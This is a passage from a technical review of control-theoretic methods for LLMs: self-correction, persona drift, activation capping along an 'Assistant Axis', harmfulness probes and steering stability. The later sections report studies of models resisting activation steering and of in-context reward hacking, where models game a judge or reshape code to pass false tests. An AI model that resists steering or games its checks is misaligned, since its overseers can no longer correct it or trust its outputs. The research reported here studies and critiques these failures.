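which is another way of saying that $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$. The condition gets much stricter as a model improves. At an accuracy of 60% the model must be 1.5 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and at 95% it must be 19 times as likely. Better models may also be worse at fixing the errors they still make. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that a stronger model fixed 16.7% of its errors and a weaker one 26.8%.

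Liu and Meng tested self-correction on school mathematics, harder mathematics and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and didn't change for o4-mini. GPT-5 and several other models got worse. The models that avoided a loss all changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. This threshold can't apply in general, because how large $b$ can be without lowering accuracy depends on $a$ and on the starting accuracy.

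A prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it lowered $b$ from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. When $b$ is zero, the model no longer changes right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy can't fall. The useful finding is that a change of prompt was enough to bring $b$ down to zero. The original loss also shows how small error rates add up, because at a constant 2% per round it takes at least four rounds to lose 6.2 points.

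To apply the rule, someone has to measure $a$, $b$ and $p$ on questions with known answers. These measurements may not hold for harder or unfamiliar questions.

### A controller built from self-checks

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) combines several self-checks into one sensor. GPT-4 answers a question five times, rates its confidence in each step and checks whether each step follows from the one before. A weighted sum of disagreement between the answers, low confidence and failed checks gives a severity score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.3, the system classifies the error as faulty arithmetic, a gap in the logic or a false premise, and asks for the matching repair. It returns to the previous answer if the score rises by more than 0.1, and allows at most three rounds. Wu and colleagues say they use control theory as a design vocabulary and don't prove stability.

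CyberCorrect raised accuracy on its own set of 440 reasoning tasks from 58.4% without correction to 79.8%. The best competing method, which breaks an answer into claims and verifies each one, reached 73.6%. CyberCorrect needed 14.7 calls to the model per task, while the competing method needed 6.2. A simpler version of CyberCorrect that measured only disagreement reached 77.9% with 7.3 calls, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the elaborate sensor.

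CyberCorrect fixed 68.7% of the wrong answers, which should have added 28.6 points and brought accuracy to 87%. Accuracy ended at 79.8%, so about one in eight of the initially right answers must have turned wrong, assuming that the system started from the same answers as the uncorrected model. The paper doesn't report this loss. Under the two-state model, if these rates stayed the same, the procedure would lower the accuracy of any language model that started above about 85%.

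Wu and colleagues report an "overshoot rate" of 8.2% for CyberCorrect and 13.9% for the best rival. The rate measures how often the sensor's severity score rises by more than 0.1, though they interpret it as how often a correction makes an answer worse. Their "convergence rate" likewise counts runs in which the score stops changing, whether or not the answer is right. On 100 tasks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human judgements of severity, so it is informative but far from exact.

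A model's judgement of its own answers can be unreliable feedback even when the model can produce the right one. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini, given eight attempts at each of 86 competition mathematics problems, found a correct solution to 54.7% of them but picked a correct one for only 41.9%. An exact checker would have picked a correct solution whenever the eight attempts included one.

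CyberCorrect's benefit also shrank on tasks from other sources. It removed 51% of the failures on its own benchmark, but 32% on StrategyQA and 16% on MATH. These are public sets of multi-step reasoning questions and mathematics problems, respectively. The best rival's benefit shrank by a similar proportion, from 37% to 20% and 10%, so the controller's settings are probably not the main cause. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark by planting the same three kinds of error that their detector looks for, and mistakes in other tasks don't always fit those categories.

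## Can control stop a model drifting over a long conversation?

A conversation can run to hundreds of rounds, while revising a draft takes only a few. Over that time, a model may gradually stop following its instructions, pursuing its goal or staying in character. Researchers call this *drift*.

Drift is movement away from a reference, and studies choose different references. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) questions a model about its assigned character before a conversation starts, repeats the questions later and measures how much the answers have changed. Other studies compare the model with a stronger model at the same point in the conversation, or with its own usual activations. A model that plays its character badly from the first reply and never changes has no drift by *SPASM*'s measure, but may differ greatly from a stronger model.

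### Why a late turn is a new kind of input

Engineers often calibrate steering on single questions, but by the fiftieth turn of a conversation, much of the input is text that the model wrote itself, including its faults. A controller adds to this shift by changing the replies that later become input. By steering activations, it also changes the information that the model stores from earlier tokens and uses when processing new ones.

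*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that three methods of making Qwen3-8B express a chosen concept all worked less well over a long conversation than on the opening turn. The experiment tuned each method on the opening turn, then continued for 19 turns with the settings fixed and the same follow-up messages for every subject. With a difference-in-means vector, the share of replies that expressed the concept and read fluently fell from 36% to 10%, because the text got stuck in repetition. The share fell from 91% to 71% with an instruction in the system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method.

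Models also drift without steering. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Qwen3-14B expressed certain values strongly in its first reply and more mildly later, moving in the direction the simulated user was pushing. When a fixed vector steered Llama-3.1-8B towards valuing power, the effect grew for three or four turns and then faded.

### Does divergence level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that drift grows with every turn in *Drift No More?*. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B rewrite a passage over eight turns. Each version had to have three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words, but the user made conflicting requests, such as to add a personal anecdote. The models also played customers with fixed goals in τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations.

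The reference was GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the full history. At each turn, the researchers computed the KL divergence $D_t$ between the two models' token probabilities. They describe its course as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g$ is the systematic tendency to move up or down, $\eta_t$ is noise no larger than $\varepsilon$, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g$ pushes high values down and low values up strongly enough, but not so strongly that they overshoot ever further, the divergence settles around an equilibrium $D^*$.

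Dongre and colleagues illustrate this with the bound

$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t |D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\varepsilon - \bar\delta}{1-\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the reminders. They conclude that reminders lower the equilibrium when $\bar\delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. But the right side then eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance. A steady push moves the equilibrium without reducing the noise around it. If $g$ is linear, any positive $\bar\delta$ lowers the equilibrium by $\bar\delta/(1-\lambda)$, and the noise can still cause deviations of up to $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$.

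In the experiments, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band. To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, which crosses zero at $D^* = -a/b$. The multiplier in the table is $1+b$, the share of a deviation that carries over to the next turn:

| Model | Equilibrium without reminders | Equilibrium with reminders | Multiplier without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
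| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 0.59 | 0.04 → −0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.79 | 15.71 | −0.05 → −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.39 | 17.57 | −0.43 → −1.44 |

Dongre and colleagues call the downward shift consistent, but the equilibrium rose slightly for the 70-billion-parameter model and fell by 14% for the smaller Llama. The GPT-4.1 row is puzzling because GPT-4.1 is also the reference, and elsewhere the paper reports that GPT-4.1's divergence from itself is below 0.05.

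The negative slopes $b$, which they read as evidence of a restoring force, would also appear without one. Suppose the divergence at each turn is an independent random draw with an average of 15. After a draw of 20, the next is 5 lower on average, so a line fitted to the change in divergence against the current divergence has a slope of exactly −1 and explains half the variance. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B were −0.96 and −1.05, and each line explained 49% of the variance. These results fit a model that differs from GPT-4.1 by about the same amount in every reply, plus noise, so they are not evidence that the model drifts and is then pulled back.

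The fits also rest on very little data. The rank correlations in the paper are all values that seven points can produce, so each line seems to be fitted to only the seven changes between eight turns. Having so few points may explain the multiplier of −1.44, which would mean that the loop swings wider each turn. The experiment shows no runaway drift over eight turns, but it is weak evidence about a conversation of a hundred turns.

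### Is a plateau good enough?

A plateau is acceptable only if its level is. In τ-bench, a judge model rated how well the simulated customers kept to their goals and profiles, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without reminders, the averages were between 2.7 and 2.9, which is stable but not good. With reminders at turns 4 and 7 they rose to between 3.3 and 3.4, while divergence fell by 6% to 12%. (The paper also mentions divergence reductions of up to 30%. These seem to come from a table whose values are less than a tenth as large, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

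Keeping divergence bounded isn't enough when a rule is strict, because the model can still break the rule at every turn. In one example with a limit of 130 words, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 170 words and then 160, and dropped to 125 after a reminder.

### Reminders on a timer and reminders on demand

These reminders are open loop because they arrive at fixed turns whether or not the model has drifted. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared scheduled reminders with reminders triggered by measured drift, in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. In each 28-turn conversation, the model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

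The scheduled versions intervened three times. The triggered versions intervened when the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from the first rating. The message was either a general reminder to stay in character or the full character description. In another triggered version, a monitoring model received the ratings for each symptom and wrote a specific instruction, such as to show more restlessness. Each message stayed in the context for only one reply.

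| Method | First → last score | Change per rating, from the second rating on |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 → 7.6 | −2.39 |
| Scheduled general reminder | 26.9 → 10.9 | −1.86 |
| Triggered general reminder | 26.6 → 10.6 | −1.74 |
| Scheduled full description | 26.3 → 13.2 | −1.56 |
| Triggered full description | 26.2 → 12.9 | −1.47 |
| Triggered specific instruction | 26.6 → 18.9 | −0.32 |

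Triggering brought no clear benefit, although it usually led to four or five interventions instead of three. Leins and colleagues suggest that triggered interventions come only once the error is already large, while scheduled ones can come earlier. The specific instruction reduced the rate of decline by 87%. With the other triggered methods, the error determined only when to intervene, while with this one it also determined what to correct.

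Even the best method never brought the score back to its target. The score fell eight points, about six of them by the second rating, before any intervention was possible. The controller then nearly stopped the decline. The uncontrolled conversations did not level off within 28 turns, so the levelling-off in *Drift No More?* is not a general rule.

The 87% may overstate the benefit, because the monitor corrected the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. The monitor also had access to the recent conversation, and Leins and colleagues did not test specific instructions on a fixed schedule. The setpoint is the model's own behaviour at the first rating, so a poor portrayal at the start becomes the target.

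### Where conversations settle

Wang and colleagues found attractors when one model repeatedly paraphrased a sentence. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looked for them in 20-turn debates between two models. The study used seven models and 20 controversial topics, and represented the meaning and style of each reply as a list of 384 numbers. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region typical of that model. The regions also appeared when the two copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

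To show that models end in separate regions, Ko and Geiping use a score that compares the distance between a model's endpoints and the nearest other model's endpoints with the spread of the model's own endpoints. They take scores above 1 as evidence of separation, and all the scores exceed 1. But the squared distances in the numerator already include the spread of both sets, so any two sets of scattered points would score above 1, and two identical sets would score 2. Gemini Flash's score of 4.08 suggests real separation, but most of the others are close to 2 and are weak evidence on their own.

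The differences in style are more convincing. A judge model rated, from 0 to 1, how much each model commented on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 and the next-highest model 0.12. The study doesn't show that these regions are attractors in the strict sense, since nobody pushed a conversation out of its region to see whether it came back.

When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way from its own endpoint to its partner's, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%, though GPT-4.1 nano appeared in only one of the 17 pairs. So where a conversation settles depends on the partner as well as the model, and an equilibrium measured with one simulated user may not hold for another.

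Some of this influence can be reduced without a feedback controller. Luo and Laban found that a model talking to another model can confuse who said what and begin to mirror its partner. They relabelled the history so that each model saw every message as either its own or its partner's. This reduced drift in all three models they tested and eliminated the mirroring in a check by human raters.

### The Assistant Axis

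Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside the model for a sensor for drift. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester or ghost, with five different prompts per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role. For each remaining role, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answers. They did the same for answers in the model's normal character, the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to be.

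The *Assistant Axis* is the average for the normal character minus the average over all fully played roles. It is a difference-in-means vector like those in earlier sections, but it contrasts one character with hundreds of others. It closely matches the main direction in which the roles differ from one another, with analysts and consultants towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other.

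Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along the axis by having other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to their normal position when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept them close to it, while emotional disclosures and demands that they describe inner experience moved them away.

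A model's position depended mainly on the latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Drift therefore looks more like a disturbance that the user renews at every turn than an error that accumulates. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker for insider trading and returned to its normal range after several requests for ordinary explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

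That recovery counts against a claim in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026). According to this theoretical paper, drift can slow down but never reverse unless someone clears the context, because the uncorrected text remains there. The uncorrected text does remain, but newer text can outweigh it.

A model's position on the axis only partly predicts whether its answers will be harmful. Lu and colleagues put a model into a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The further the first reply was from the model's normal assistant character, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

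### Activation capping

*Activation capping* prevents an activation from falling below a minimum position on the axis. With $v$ as the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ as the minimum, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v^\top h - \tau,\, 0).$$

Lu and colleagues apply a correction at several consecutive layers. Like the one in *LiSeCo*, it moves an activation just far enough to reach the threshold and leaves activations already past the threshold unchanged. The loop is closed because the correction equals the measured shortfall, so the gain is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

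They considered four thresholds, taken from the distribution of positions in the role-play data, and chose the 25th percentile. They note that the average reply in the normal character lies at about the same point. If so, many ordinary replies fall below the threshold, so the controller also acts in conversations that haven't drifted.

The test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a character willing to do harm. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The best capping settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, so probably a quarter to a third of the attacks still worked. Performance didn't fall overall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

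Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same attacks and tests. With so many prompts, picking the best setting probably inflates the result only a little, but the 60% is still an in-distribution figure. The data used to set the threshold also came from answers to single questions, many of which the model gave while playing a role.

Lu and colleagues compared the capping settings only on single prompts, so long conversations were not used at that stage. Some of the topics in those conversations were not new, because one of the single-prompt tests covers emotional intelligence. The researchers tried capping on a few chosen cases, including an emotional crisis and a user with growing delusions about AI, but did not measure how often it prevents harm in long conversations. The cases came from conversations in which the uncapped model had behaved badly, which favours the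 capped model in the comparison. Lu and colleagues also used these cases to validate the chosen settings, so they may not be a fully independent test. They report no capping results for long coding or writing conversations, where the main risk is unnecessary intervention.

It is also unclear what the sensor measures while the model reads a user's message. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a small experiment that capped Qwen 3 32B only while it wrote its own replies. Readings on the replies stayed near the assistant end of the axis, but readings on the user's messages hardly changed. One interpretation is that the axis represents the user during those messages, instead of the model's own character. Lu and colleagues capped every token, so they may also have changed how the model represented the user.

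### What a replayed conversation leaves out

In the case studies, Lu and colleagues recorded conversations with uncapped models and then sent the same user messages to the capped versions. Without capping, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it responded to the signs of a crisis by suggesting contact with other people. Capped Qwen stopped encouraging a user with delusions and answered more cautiously.

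But the user messages were replayed from a recording, so the users couldn't react to the changed answers. Someone who gets a cautious reply on the third turn may calm down, leave, argue or try another approach. Lu and colleagues found that the replayed messages still fitted the conversation fairly well, which makes the answers comparable but doesn't show how users would have responded. Replay therefore leaves the loop open between the model's answer and the user's next message. This matters because the latest user message was the best predictor of the model's position on the axis.

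The recorded user keeps escalating as if the model had agreed, which may make the test harder than real use. But the test could also be too easy, because a real user who wanted agreement might look for wording that gets past the cap. A better test would compare rates of harm over many conversations in which a simulated user responds freely to each version of the model.

### Newer models and longer sessions

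Capping requires access to a model's activations, and Lu and colleagues tested it only on open models without reasoning. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a similar cap to keep a steered model writing coherent English. It sets the threshold midway between the tails of two distributions, one from describing a concept and one from acting it out. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but the paper doesn't test whether the cap prevents drift.

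For the strongest current models, the evidence concerns prompts. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions with coding agents, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched a typical assistant's. The baseline was the same model's answer after meaningless filler text of equal length.

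In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. This gap usually appeared early and didn't keep growing. Summarising the context to save space, as coding agents do automatically, had almost no effect on it. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 had almost none, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but five judges disagreed on its direction.

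Ding and colleagues then inserted one short exchange before the question, which brought nearly every model close to the top score. This correction is also open loop. The exchange includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, shortly before questions about its preferences, and answers that deny having any score higher. On new kinds of formatting task, the exchange helped no more than a placebo with the same structure but no mention of the model's character. It probably acts as a general reset rather than correcting the specific drift.

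Steering along one internal axis did not restore the assistant-like answers in these sessions. Lu and colleagues had found that coding conversations hardly moved their models along the Assistant Axis, but measuring along a single axis can miss a change that shows up in the text.

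## Why can a controller fail on inputs unlike its calibration data?

A controller can fail on unfamiliar text because the sensor may misread the text, the model may respond to a correction more strongly than expected, or the setpoint may not suit the task. By contrast, a thermostat still works when a window is open because the window doesn't change the thermometer, the heater or the temperature that the owner wants. Even a well-chosen correction can damage the model's other abilities or reach its limit, and the model sometimes counteracts it.

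### The sensor misreads the text

If an unwanted feature has a strength of 6 but the sensor reads 1, subtracting 90% of the reading leaves a strength of 5.1. How much further corrections help depends on how the sensor is wrong. If it always reads a sixth of the true strength, each correction removes 15% of what is left, and ten corrections reduce the strength to about 1.2. If it always reads 5 too low, the strength settles at 5, where the reading is 0.

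Many controllers read activations with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Each probe learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset. The researchers then tested it on held-out prompts from those datasets and on three datasets it had never seen. The table gives the percentage classified correctly for two of the seven models:

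| Model and harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The probe in the last row missed nearly every harmful request in the two new harmful datasets. A controller that relied on it would have measured no error for those requests and done nothing. The best HarmBench result for any of the seven models was 30.5%.

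Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless sentences from two of the datasets, the probes classed 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had therefore mostly learned how harmful requests tend to be phrased.

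Part of the collapse may come from the threshold, because a probe can rank harmful requests above harmless ones and still classify all of them as harmless. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives some support for this. Its probes, trained on a base model, ranked prompts about as well in two later versions of that model, even though the direction for harmfulness had turned by up to 35°. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

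A controller acts on the size of the error, so a sensor that only ranks inputs correctly is not enough. A 35° turn alone would shrink a reading to 82% of its value (cos 35°), which is harmless in most loops. A constant offset is worse because it shifts the point where the loop settles.

A controller can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when it uses the sensor that performed best on familiar data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares ways of estimating how confident a model should be. One variant was well calibrated on in-distribution data, but after a shift between mathematics datasets it did worse than the model's raw token probabilities.

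### The model responds differently

The one-number loop is stable when the response $b$ times the gain $k$ is between 0 and 2. A gain of 0.8 is therefore stable when the response is 1, and each correction leaves a fifth of the error. If the response on a new input is 3, each correction with the same gain multiplies the error by −1.4, so the error grows and changes sign each time.

The table compares this loop with a stored sequence of corrections, namely the ones that the loop applied to a calibration input with an error of 10 (8, 1.6, 0.32 and so on). Both start from an error of 10 on the new input:

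| Corrections so far | Stored, response 0.5 | Feedback, response 0.5 | Stored, response 3 | Feedback, response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | −14 | −14 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | −18.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.2 | −19.8 | −27.4 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.3 | −20.0 | 38.4 |

Feedback eventually does better than the stored corrections for any response between 0 and 2.5, except exactly 1, where both remove the error. Above 2.5, feedback amplifies the shift, while the stored corrections do a fixed amount of harm.

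*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* explains how a steering vector's effect can differ between inputs. A vector added at one layer affects the output through the Jacobian of all later layers, and that Jacobian depends on the input. The paper estimated how sharply a behavioural loss curves as the steering vector changes. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the curvature was 50 to 3,727 times as large along the sharpest direction as along the flattest one estimated. These are averages over twelve prompts, so they don't show how much the response differs between topics or languages.

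A stability theorem by Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, shows what a controller's guarantee has to assume about the response. At each token, their controller decides whether to add a steering vector of fixed size. It measures the strength $s_t$ of the wanted feature in standard deviations from the calibration average. The theorem assumes that

$$s_{t+1} = \phi\,s_t + (1-\phi)\,s_0 + g\,m_t + \eta_t,$$

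where $\phi$ is the share of the strength that carries over to the next token, $s_0$ is the level without steering, $g$ is the effect of steering one token and $\eta_t$ is noise. The switch $m_t$ is 1 if the controller steers the token and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of steering is

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $p_0$ is a base rate, $e_t$ is the shortfall from the setpoint, $\bar e_t$ is a moving average of recent shortfalls, and $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ are gains. If $\beta$ is the weight of the newest shortfall in that average, the loop is stable when

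$$0 \le \phi - g\kappa_p < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+\phi-g\kappa_p)}{\beta}.$$

With $\phi = 0.5$, $\kappa_p = 0.3$, $\kappa_i = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees stability for $g$ up to about 1.67. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in this example the loop stays stable up to about 4.8. The designer chooses the gains, but $\phi$ and $g$ describe how the model responds to the current text. The theorem treats both as constants, so estimating them on calibration texts doesn't guarantee stability on texts where their values differ.

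### The setpoint is wrong for the situation

A controller that limits violent content might be calibrated on texts where the feature has an average strength of 2, and its designer might choose a target of 1. A history student then asks about a battle, and an accurate answer needs a strength of 4. The sensor measures 4 correctly and the model responds as expected. The controller removes 90% of the error of 3, which lowers the strength to 1.3, and the answer loses most of its content. A fixed correction of 1 would have lowered the strength only to 3.

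The loop does harm here by moving the model toward its setpoint, so a higher gain would make the harm worse. The controller of Eshraghi and colleagues can have the same problem because its setpoint is defined on a scale set by the calibration data, where 0 is the average calibration text. If good legal prose normally scores two standard deviations below that average, the controller will keep steering it.

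The closest evidence comes from *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which calibrates a threshold for when a model should answer and when it should abstain, so that its error rate stays below a target. When the threshold was calibrated on an easier dataset, two models answered too readily on a harder one, and their error rates were several times the target. They were too cautious on the easier dataset when the threshold was calibrated on the harder one. A third model, about equally accurate on both datasets, stayed close to the target in both cases. The harder questions explain part of the excess error, and a change in how the confidence score behaved explains the rest, so a controller can have a wrong setpoint and an inaccurate sensor at the same time.

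### The correction does damage or reaches its limit

A designer can test in advance how much a fixed correction harms the model's writing, but a feedback correction grows with the error, so a new input can produce a larger correction than any tested. With a gain of 0.9 and calibration errors of up to 4, the largest tested correction is 3.6. A new input with an error of 10 receives a correction of 9, whose effect on the text is untested. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that too little steering doesn't change behaviour and too much degrades performance.

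Capping the correction at 3.6 avoids the untested range but leaves an error of 6.4. The controller of Eshraghi and colleagues has a natural cap because it can't steer more than every token. In the example above, let $g = 1$, with a setpoint of 0.4 and a base rate of 20%. The table shows the average error, in standard deviations, when the unsteered strength falls on a new kind of text, ignoring random fluctuations:

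| Fall in unsteered strength | Error when steering a fixed 20% of tokens | Error with feedback | Tokens steered by feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 100% |

Feedback halves the error as long as it has tokens left to steer. Once it steers all of them, it removes 1.6 standard deviations of error, however large the shift. The stability theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the probability of steering a token stays strictly between 0 and 1. Eshraghi and colleagues designed the controller to steer only some of the tokens because steering every token makes the text less fluent, so a large enough shift brings back that loss of fluency.

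### The model resists steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML 2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes began on the wrong topic, broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, although the steering continued. McKenzie and colleagues call this *Endogenous Steering Resistance* (ESR).

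A judge model split the answers at such restarts and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers. In roughly half of those, or 3.8% of all answers, the last attempt scored higher than the first. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. In one example, the model was supposed to explain probability while the steering pushed it towards body positions. Its first attempt scored 0, and its second, which included a stray reference to a law of optics, scored 75.

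Reading its own off-topic text can be enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't detect the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to an unsteered copy, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Steering also makes the second attempt harder: about half of the steered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about 95% of the unsteered copy's.

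McKenzie and colleagues argue that on-topic text in the context explains only about half of what follows a restart. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before them and 30.4 after a clean on-topic passage, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. But an episode counts as ESR only if the later attempt improved. If the researchers used only such episodes, then only the 54.5 comes from selected successes, which could account for much of the difference.

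The model's resistance acts like a second controller with its own setpoint. Suppose that at each step the steering moves a feature 50% of the way towards 5, while the model moves it 30% of the way towards 0. The feature settles at about 3.1. If the model instead moves it 50% of the way towards 0 on a new input, the feature settles at 2.5.

Explicit resistance would rarely matter at a rate of 3.8%, although the measure misses silent recoveries. The rate also depends on the prompt. An instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised it to 14.8%, so a controller could meet more resistance under a system prompt that its designer never tried. The steering in these experiments was deliberately unhelpful, so returning to the question was the right response. McKenzie and colleagues warn that ESR could also interfere with steering meant to make a model safer, but they didn't test this.

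### The loop rewards the wrong thing

When the sensor is a judge, repeated revision can produce text that the judge scores highly but human readers do not. In 2024, researchers began to call this *in-context reward hacking*, because it happens within one conversation and without any training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times. A second copy of the model scored every draft and suggested changes. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, but human readers using the same criteria rated the last drafts lower. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

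The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones seems to have come from the history that author and judge shared. A judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. When author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier dialogue, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which revising tweets to attract more engagement made them more toxic.

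Later work examined when extra optimisation does harm. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), choosing outputs more aggressively by an imperfect score can raise true quality up to a *hacking threshold* and lower it after that. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this decline isn't inevitable. If the score is always too high by the same amount, picking the best-scoring of several drafts still picks the best draft. However, the same constant offset would leave a controller with a setpoint permanently off target.

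In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on partly false feedback. Models wrote programs for 184 problems and revised them up to eight times. After each attempt, the model saw one example test that its program had failed, but the researchers had swapped the expected results of two of the tests. They measured success with hidden tests that were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 68.9% to 51.2%, although it improved steadily when all the example tests were correct. GPT-5's rate alternately fell and rose over successive drafts, from 82.4% to 71.4%, 79.7%, 73.4% and 79.5%. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy the latest test and often undid the change when a correct test followed.

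Both models are from 2025. The false tests contradicted the problem statement, so a careful programmer could have noticed the error. The most common fault was reinterpreting the problem to make the false test look right. Deliberate-looking shortcuts, such as storing the expected answer in the program, were rarer in most models. A feedback loop with a bad sensor, such as a false test, can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one even if the model isn't trying to exploit anything.

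### Designing for a stated range

Robust control, the remedy that Perrier proposed, looks for a controller that works everywhere in a stated range of uncertainty. In the one-number loop, suppose the response lies between $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$, both positive. The gain with the best worst case is

$$k = \frac{2}{b_{\min}+b_{\max}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad |1-bk| \le \frac{b_{\max}-b_{\min}}{b_{\max}+b_{\min}}.$$

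For responses between 1 and 3, this gives a gain of 0.5, and every correction at least halves the error. The unstable example above would have settled with this gain. But it corrects familiar inputs more slowly than the gain of 0.8, which removed four fifths of the error each time. For responses between 0.1 and 10, the worst-case multiplier is 0.98, and reducing an error to a tenth can take about 115 corrections. No gain works if the range includes zero or negative responses, and steering pushes some inputs the wrong way.

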